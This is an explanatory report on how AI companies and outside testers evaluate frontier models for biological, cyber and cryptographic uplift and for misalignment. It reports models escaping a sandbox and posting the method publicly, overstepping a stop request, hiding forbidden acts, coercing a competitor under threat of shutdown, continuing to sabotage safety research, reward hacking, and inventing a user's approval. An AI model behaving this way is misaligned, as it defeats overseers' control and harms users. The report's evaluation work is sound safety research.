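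### The judgement on Mythos 5.1

That distinction became harder to maintain with the next models. In June 2026 Anthropic said its judgement on Mythos 5 was "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. This would have been hard to reconcile with the old wording of CB-2, but since May a model has met the threshold only if it can replace a scarce expert.

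In September Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not do that either. The system card lists four weaknesses. The model rarely had new ideas and kept arriving at the same design, however people prompted it. It went along with weak plans and told users not to worry about real obstacles until they challenged it. It sometimes misreported what published studies had found. It also gave precise figures that were guesses, some of them wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew the field caught these errors more often, while others carried them into their work.

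In one exercise with contrary results, Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, gave five teams 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a PhD-level biologist with someone skilled at using language models. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

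CB-2 is about whether a model can stand in for a specialist, and here it largely did. The firm and Anthropic both concluded that the generalists had mostly overcome their lack of expertise. Five teams are too few to establish much, no team worked without the model for comparison, and specialists still noticed problems the model missed. Protecting a crop is also a different task from making a weapon. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a confident "no", and Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain of its judgement.

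The experts also used a helpful-only version, in which Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat worse than in the released model. If so, the red teaming made Mythos 5.1 look less capable than it is. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same broad biology safeguards as Mythos 5, which go beyond those on weaker models, so the decision about the threshold had less practical effect than it could have.

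### Larger trials and laboratory studies

Other groups have run bigger trials, and their results partly agree with Anthropic's. Models help most clearly with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which novices worked on eight sets of biology problems. Accuracy was about 5% for those with only the internet and just over 17% for those with models, which is 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, above the specialists' average.

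Amazon ran a much larger planning trial on one of its own models before release, with 527 participants who had little training. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes three groups: one planned an attack with only the internet, another had the model from the start, and the third planned without the model and then revised the plan with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

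Amazon found "material" uplift for radiological weapons but none for biological or chemical ones. After Amazon added training and filters, the model no longer exceeded the limits. The negative result for biology partly reflects a strict definition of "material." The model had to improve people's results on the same measure both when they planned from scratch and when they revised, and each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. This rule makes false alarms less likely, but it also makes a real effect easier to miss, which is the more dangerous error when the harm would be catastrophic.

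A company can also make uplift look smaller by choosing a stronger comparison. The AI developer Reflection compared its model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, instead of with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the aim was to measure how much risk the release would add. That is a fair question about one release, but the comparison shows little about how dangerous the two models are compared with having neither. The trial was small and covered one pathogen, and its result was not statistically significant.

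All of these studies tested only written or on-screen work. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 people had the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants were trained only in safety and had to learn how to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

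Four people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The models did seem to help with individual steps. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the model group got through. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely.

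So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. The result is better evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 than evidence of no effect. The trial was also not fully independent of the AI industry, because one of its two named funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic had said it was co-sponsoring a laboratory study through the Forum. The funders commented on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

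Earlier laboratory studies were smaller. In 2024, Anthropic had eight people try basic protocols and saw no uplift, though everyone did surprisingly well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a chosen protein. None of these studies tested experienced biologists, who may gain the most from a model.

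### Why a good plan can fail in the laboratory

Much laboratory skill is hard to put into words. A person has to learn what healthy cells look like and how to avoid contaminating a sample, and a video may teach this better than text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

A novice also can't easily tell when a model is wrong. In the DNA task, models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Between the second week and the eighth, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Experts write test questions in the precise terms that bring out a good answer, so the tests don't reveal this problem. *Artificial intelligence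 and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices, since they can ask better questions and check the replies.

However, lack of practical skill may be a weaker barrier than experts assumed. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected. The trial may also understate how much models can help someone who uses them well, since four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. But heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, and participants did not have to set up a laboratory or buy supplies.

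The largest source of doubt is the age of the models. Most of the trial used systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are far less capable than the models of late 2026. No published laboratory trial of this size has tested a Mythos-class model.

### Acting before the proof arrives

The Active Site result surprised specialists and people with strong forecasting records, who had expected 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. In an article for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, one of the trial's senior researchers accepts that the result lowers current estimates of risk, but argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them. Others could reasonably conclude from the same result that companies should wait for laboratory evidence before they restrict useful models.

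Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Good classifiers take months to build, so a company that starts building them after a worrying result will either delay its model or release it with poor protection. METR's article proposes large trials about every six months, with quick automated tests in between.

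This plan assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which is possible for a model on its own computers but not for one that people have already downloaded. The plan also doesn't specify how large an effect should cause alarm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers one rough guide. Forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

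Evidence from real use is unlikely to settle the matter sooner. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic blocked several users in 2026 whose activity looked close to weapons research, but it does not know whether they meant harm, because the same work can lead to a vaccine. Researchers also cannot ethically test a weapon plan by carrying it out, as Gupta and colleagues point out, so the only conclusive proof would be an attack. This uncertainty is a strong argument for safeguards that a company can later relax. It is a weaker argument for withholding a model, because that would also deny it to people working on vaccines.

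## Testing for the ability to carry out cyberattacks

A red team can test cyberattacks directly, unlike biological weapons, by setting up a computer and letting a model attack it. The team usually hides a piece of text, called a flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. If the model returns the flag, the attack worked. A program can score the result, and other people can repeat the attack to check it.

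The tests range from puzzles to simulated company networks, and the harder ones include more of what a real attacker has to do. Companies have to keep adopting harder tests because new models soon solve nearly everything in the easier ones.

### Practice puzzles

The simplest tests are puzzles from capture-the-flag competitions, where people practise breaking into computers. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that, within a year, Claude had gone from solving less than a quarter of a set written for high-school competitions to nearly all of it. The company also wrote new puzzles to check that Claude was not relying on answers it had seen during training.

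Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles from four competitions, remained useful for longer. Anthropic's best model solved about 5% of them in early 2024. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third, with five attempts at each. In April 2026, Anthropic ran 35 of the puzzles on Mythos Preview, which solved each one in all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench no longer provided enough information about its newest models.

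A model that fails simple puzzles is unlikely to be a dangerous attacker, so earlier models' low scores were reassuring. High scores are harder to interpret because each puzzle tests a few skills on a small system designed to be solvable, whereas real programs can have millions of lines of code and no obvious way in.

### Finding flaws in real software

CyberGym tests models on real open-source programs. The model receives a general description of a known flaw and has to reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. By September, Anthropic had dropped this test too because it was saturated.

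An internal Anthropic test called OSS-Fuzz gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, without a description or any hints about where a flaw might be. Mythos 5.1 found something in 78.7% of attempts, about the same as Mythos 5 (80.0%) and Claude Opus 5 (79.4%). But Mythos 5.1 got the top score, for taking control of the program, on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5.

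Models that are equally good at finding software flaws can differ a lot in how well they use them. Triggering a flaw often just makes a program crash. To break in, an attacker needs an **exploit**, which uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never intended. The difference between finding and exploiting flaws matters for release decisions because attackers need to do both, while maintainers mostly need to find them.

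A company can't easily keep a model from gaining cyberattack skills by leaving cybersecurity out of the training. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and thinks the model's skill at them probably came from general improvement.

### Writing working exploits

Anthropic's main test of exploit writing grew out of work with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had helped find several flaws in Firefox 147 but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. After Mozilla fixed the flaws in the next version, Anthropic turned the task into a test. The model being tested gets 50 groups of crashes from the old version and five attempts at each group. It has to decide which crashes are useful, then build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. A working exploit scores 1, and partial control of the program scores 0.5.

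Opus 4.6 got at least partial control in 15.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 84%, according to *Firefox 147*, a web page that gives the figures from the charts in the Mythos Preview system card. Later models improved mostly at building full exploits. Opus 5 got at least partial control in 87.2% of attempts but built a full exploit in 52.4%. Mythos 5 built one in 88.4%, and Mythos 5.1 in 98.0%, or 245 of 250 attempts.

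Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, whichever crashes it started from. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the model still got at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts but built a full exploit in only 4.4%. The September system card gives results only for the original test, so it's unclear whether Mythos 5.1 became better at exploiting hard flaws or just more reliable with the two easy ones.

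Red teams also have models look for unreported flaws in current software. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, with little human help, found such flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and in many cases wrote exploits for them. Anthropic gave the model only to partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive programme, largely for this reason.

### Attacking a simulated company network

An attacker who breaks into one machine may still be far from anything valuable. Evaluators use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out many steps in sequence, recover from mistakes and keep track of a long operation. In March 2025, Claude still needed specially built tools to carry out a multi-step attack on a network of about 50 machines.

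The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a cyber range, or simulated network, called The Last Ones. A model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a network that includes industrial equipment.

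The institute then received a newer snapshot of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The first snapshot might also have done better with a larger computing budget, since its results were still improving when it reached the limit.

AISI also tracks how quickly models are improving by estimating the longest task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is unclear by how much, because AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight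 hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's August announcement that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra relied on a few days of tests and some expert assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes the earlier assessment as finding that the model "might" reach that level, and reports that after more tests the company "now" believed it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives the fullest account of the evidence.

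OpenAI had already retired the puzzles it used to test for the High level because models were scoring at or near the maximum. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then broke in using a different published flaw from memory.

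OpenAI built a new version of the test with 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported, although the task was only to exploit known ones.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 achieved full control in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, or 54%. Comparing this figure with OpenAI's perfect score on the original test doesn't show how far apart the models are, because OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeds, while Anthropic counts every run.

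The other tests compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol under the same scoring. The last three in the table come from Irregular, an outside security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
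| FrontierCyber | Attack current software and devices with no planted flaw | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a long attack in several stages | 27% on average | 59% on average |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion | Complete short tasks in evading defences | 51% on average | 52% on average |

The most direct evidence came from two experiments that OpenAI's own experts supervised. They gave Astra a goal, standard research tools, and the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

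After 29 hours Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and has not named the products.

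This is strong evidence that Astra can attack some well-protected systems by itself. However, OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" such systems, and the outside results are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes previously unknown flaws that the model exploited in a database system, a browser component and a phone. But Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The difference may come partly from the time and helpers that OpenAI gave the model, or from what each organisation counts as hardened.

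OpenAI had good reason to make the designation, although someone could reasonably argue that two targets and a set of partial successes do not amount to "many". If OpenAI was too cautious, the result was some delay and inconvenience, whereas too little caution could have put a very capable tool for cyberattacks on sale with weaker protections.

Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1, published on the same day as OpenAI's September post, shows how much these labels depend on definitions. Anthropic's framework for complying with AI laws, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, has two tiers of cyber risk. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier, for models that still need human input to complete large operations, but noted that it was getting closer to the upper one. The upper tier requires a model to run whole operations by itself, develop new offensive abilities and adapt to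 stay in a system. A model can meet OpenAI's threshold just by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in enough hardened systems, and Mythos Preview had already done something close to that in April. The different labels are therefore poor evidence that Astra is the more dangerous model.

### What a successful attack leaves out

Cyber results are easier to check than biological ones because testers can run an exploit to see whether it works. When the chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 disagreed, no practical experiment could settle who was right. But if a model appears to have broken into a browser, a tester can repeat the exploit. The browser's maintainers can also confirm the flaw and fix it, so the test makes people safer.

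Marking can still go wrong. Anthropic found that it had marked some correct Cybench answers as failures. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 real flaws, an AI judge decides whether the model exploited the intended flaw or took another route. Anthropic had the model it was testing judge its own attempts. Running realistic attacks also carries risks. During an ExploitGym test, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

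A larger gap in the evidence is how well models perform against defenders. AISI's ranges had no security staff responding to attacks, few of the tools that companies use to detect them, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Irregular's results suggest caution here, since Astra was much better than its predecessor at long attacks but barely better at evasion tasks. AISI is building ranges with active defences to test this further.

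Many tests also leave out part of the attack. The Firefox test removes the barrier that normally contains a compromised web page, and Irregular switched off a similar barrier in its browser challenge, so neither exploit would be enough to take over an ordinary user's computer. AISI's ranges start after the attacker has got into the network. The phone flaw that Astra found let an app change or delete text messages, but only if the app already had permission to read them. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government article, similarly says about defence that evaluations in artificial environments give a limited understanding of real-world use.

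OpenAI considers three scenarios in which these skills could lead to serious harm: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial controls, and a break-in at international financial institutions that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time or money an attacker would need. Irregular estimated that a successful attack with Astra cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, and cheaper attacks make more targets worth attacking.

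Even a good estimate of what an attack would cost doesn't show who would attack, or why. In a test, the company supplies the goal. Criminals may prefer methods they already know, and a government with its own experts may gain less from a model than a small gang would. Red teams can measure what an attacker could do with a model much better than they can predict how many people will attempt an attack.

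### Weaknesses in cryptography

Companies write thresholds for dangers they have thought of. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber thresholds describe breaking into systems and running attacks, but not finding weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. Models from both companies found such weaknesses in 2026.

The first public results were fairly limited. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports two attacks that its researchers found using Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

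Outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone with the code could see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was a subtler improvement in speed, which is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert often still has to check that it proves the right statement.

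The December findings were more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose.

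The companies were looking for this kind of ability, since they test models' cryptographic abilities before release. But no published threshold covered what to do if a model succeeded, so they had to decide case by case whom to tell, what to withhold and how to change their safeguards. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding protections to stop commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

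Withholding a model only partly addresses a discovery like this, because other researchers, or another company's model, could find the same weaknesses. According to the statement, laboratories outside the United States are also doing such work. The lasting remedy is to replace the affected cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to move their own systems to the newer standards several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

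Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, because the companies have not named the algorithms, published their methods or given exact dates for the discoveries. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a notice on 2 December calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but a joint notice that day from three US agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments could be true if the weaknesses are real but hard to use, or if they mainly threaten information that has to stay secret for years.

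## Testing how models act on their own and speed up AI research

In the biology and cyber tests, a person supplies the harmful goal and the model helps. Red teams also test for two dangers that could arise even if no one has a harmful goal. A model might act against the wishes of its users or its maker, or it might speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up.

A model is **misaligned** when it acts in ways its users or makers would not want. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released with Mythos Preview, considers six ways that a misaligned model inside an AI company could do lasting harm. They include doing deliberately poor work on safety research, planting flaws in code and corrupting the data that trains the next model. Because the model would have to both attempt the harm and succeed, Anthropic estimates the two chances separately. It judges the first mainly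 from the model's behaviour and the second from the company's own monitoring and security.

### Staged scenarios

Anthropic's broadest test of behaviour is an **automated behavioural audit**. One AI model, the investigator, receives a scenario and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test. Some scenarios involve a user with harmful aims, some give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and others are ordinary work. The investigator plays the user. It can make up the results of the model's actions or let the model work on a real but isolated computer, and it can go back and try another approach. A judge model then reads the session and scores it on several dozen measures, such as deceiving the user or ignoring explicit limits. Anthropic ran about 2,300 sessions on Mythos Preview, and about 4,100 on Mythos 5.1 after writing more scenarios.

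A finding is usually a change in the average score from one model to the next. Anthropic reports that deception and successful misuse both fell by more than half from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. In the September results, Mythos 5.1 scored better overall than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. It was more likely than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to accept claims of authority that it couldn't check, but less likely to ignore explicit limits.

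Anthropic uses Claude models to grade other Claude models, which could bias the results. To check for this, it ran the Mythos Preview audit with two sets of investigators and judges, one based on Opus 4.6 and the other on Mythos Preview itself, and found no sign that either set favoured the model it was based on. That check is worth repeating, because Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when Anthropic told it that Claude had written them. Anthropic also tested an early version of Mythos Preview with Petri, its smaller public audit tool, using judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the model scored at or near the top on the safety measures. Outsiders can't rerun the full audit because Anthropic keeps the scenarios private so that future models don't learn them in training.

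Outside testers found weaknesses that a good average score can hide. Andon Labs had an early version of Mythos Preview run a simulated vending machine business and told it to beat its competitors or be shut down. The model made one competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. Another tester never saw the model undermine safety research unprompted. The tester also started models partway through tasks in which they appeared to have already begun undermining the research. A later version of Mythos Preview continued to do so in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6.

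OpenAI looks for similar faults in its own models, and such tests led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What the model did in training

Training gives testers far more behaviour to study than any audit does. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a huge number of tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Sometimes it finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call **reward hacking**.

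Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand of Mythos Preview's training attempts. Tools based on Opus 4.6 summarised each one and rated how surprising or worrying it was. Researchers then read summaries and some of the transcripts. In about 0.05% of attempts, the model tried to get around limits on its internet access to download something that would let it skip the work. It succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic found no case in which the model used this access for anything other than the task.

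For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used classifiers that each look for one kind of misconduct. On a large group of coding tasks, the model earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of attempts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Trying to cheat was much more common. On the tasks that allow a comparison with recent models, the classifier flagged each model for it in 20% to 28% of attempts, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Anthropic cautions that whether an attempt to cheat is really bad often depends on the task, so the results depend heavily on what a reviewer decides to count.

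The review also found mistakes in Anthropic's own training. Some tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and the model could earn a reward by guessing one. Anthropic then built a separate test from tasks without this fault, and every production Claude model it tested tried to guess login details every time. Anthropic also checked all its training tasks that involve operating a computer and found that about half either rewarded cheating or made it possible. It removed those tasks from future training runs, but too late for Mythos 5.1.

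Anthropic had checked new tasks for such shortcuts before, but the older models it used weren't good enough to find them. This problem is likely to recur, since any new model may find a shortcut that the models used for checking missed.

### Monitoring real work

Anthropic's staff use new models heavily before release. An automated system later checks both ordinary use and test sessions for acts such as getting around a restriction, and researchers study what it flags.

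For Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, the system found such acts in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response, and a long task can require many. In one case the model needed a user's approval to delete something, and it quoted words the user had never written. Anthropic says that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, and that monitoring found no overtly malicious acts or long-running deception.

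At a rate of 0.01%, a million completions could include up to 100 of these acts. Anthropic gives the same upper limit for Mythos Preview and Opus 5, so the figure is too coarse to show which model behaves best. It also excludes any acts the system did not detect. Still, it is some of the best available evidence that open rule-breaking is rare in real work, which a staged scenario can't establish.

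Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all of them involving versions before the final one. When a researcher asked the model to stop one test job, it stopped every similar job that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another incident, a simulated user told it to break out of a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. The model broke out and emailed the researcher, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions did something they seemed to know was forbidden and then tried to hide it.

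The 24-hour review before this internal use had recommended going ahead. It missed the worst behaviour, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The investigator model cannot easily simulate very long work sessions, where many of the worst acts happened. Such acts are also so rare that a short test will often contain none. Anthropic plans to keep the review for future models and to run more of it in the software its staff use.

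### Why a better-behaved model may carry more risk

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, and also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. It compared the model to a careful, experienced mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs in more remote places. Likewise, a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, its methods are harder for users to follow, and people tend to give it more freedom and check it less.

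The basic reasoning is sound. If a new model breaks rules half as often per task but does ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents goes up fivefold. But the comparison makes the extra risk look more inevitable than it is. Anthropic decided how much work to give Mythos Preview and how closely to supervise it, so it could have reduced the risk by accepting fewer benefits.

A mountain guide also wants everyone to get home alive, so the comparison suits a model that is reckless while trying to do its job, which is how Anthropic interprets the early incidents. It doesn't help much with a model that has harmful goals of its own.

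The blog post *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* criticises the reasoning about risk behind the comparison. Anthropic relies on oversight to stop harmful acts that its training fails to prevent. The post grants that this may be useful for today's systems, but argues that a misaligned superintelligence would overcome it. Anthropic partly agrees about future models. While developing Mythos Preview, it found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it judged tolerable for this model but not for much more capable ones.

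### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic first rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as very low, though not fully negligible. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 much the same rating in February 2026. It rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

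In August the rating rose to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving how models had behaved during cyber evaluations. External evaluators had caught these incidents after Anthropic's own behaviour tests missed them. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but the incidents had made it less certain.

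This response seems reasonable, because a company whose tests miss something serious should trust their good results less, even if the scores haven't changed. An outsider still can't tell how much riskier "low" is than "very low", or what would move the rating to "moderate". In his post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring overall. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those it disclosed, and would not have expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

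Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.1 in September. The model did better than Mythos Preview on one of the tests of completing a hidden task unnoticed, but Anthropic argued that it had also strengthened its monitoring since April. The evidence was slightly weaker than it had been for Mythos 5 in August, because Anthropic had less experience of Mythos 5.1 in everyday use.

### Testing research ability

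The second danger is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Safety researchers would have less time to study each model before the next one arrived. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it can double the rate of progress or replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Anthropic used a set of automated research tasks to rule out such abilities in earlier models. For each task, it estimated how many hours of human work a given score represents.

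| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make a piece of low-level code run faster | 190 times faster | 399 times faster | 300 times: 40 hours |
| Speed up the training of a language model | 34 times faster | 52 times faster | Over 4 times: 4 to 8 hours |
| Forecast a series of numbers (lower error is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3: 40 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot (higher score is better) | 20.96 | 30.87 | Above 12: 4 hours |
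| Write a compiler, a program that translates code | 65.8% of hard tests passed | 77.2% | 90%: 40 hours |

Opus 4.6 once achieved a 427-fold speed-up on the first task with experimental tools, more than Mythos Preview achieved with standard tools. Mythos Preview cheated in two tasks in ways Anthropic had not seen before, and Anthropic excluded those attempts.

The tasks are now saturated, and Anthropic did not run them on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's newer test, CoBench, is closer to everyday work. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, records and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic expects a model that could replace its researchers to score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Opus 5.

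### Asking the staff

Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview's abilities. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time, so this small survey is weak evidence.

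In another survey, technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about four times. Anthropic does not think this makes research four times faster, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one staff reported.

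Suppose the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity. If a 40-fold productivity gain would double that pace, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. This estimate is rough because the true relationship may not follow a fixed power and the survey answers are uncertain. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before release, suspects that staff overestimated their gains.

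### Comparing trends

Anthropic also checks whether its models are improving faster than before. It combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into a single score for each model, using a statistical method that estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability on the same scale. It then fits one line to the scores of the earlier models and another to those of the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean ability was rising twice as fast.

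For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line started. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely, so its score was very uncertain. Even so, the result looked like the acceleration Anthropic was watching for.

Anthropic gave several reasons why the model still had not crossed the threshold. The staff who made the advances Anthropic could identify said AI had not helped them much. Any help would have come from earlier models, since Mythos Preview could not have contributed to its own development. Anthropic also looked into early reports that the model had made major discoveries and found them exaggerated.

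The most important reason was everyday experience with the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer judged, from talking to staff and watching how research was going, that the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one case, it had finished speeding up some code but ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning the same code to try to get a lucky measurement.

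Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". The task tests were no longer reassuring, and the trend had turned upward. The best explanation for the change depended on research details that Anthropic shared with outside reviewers but not with the public. The conclusion therefore relied largely on the judgement of people inside the company.

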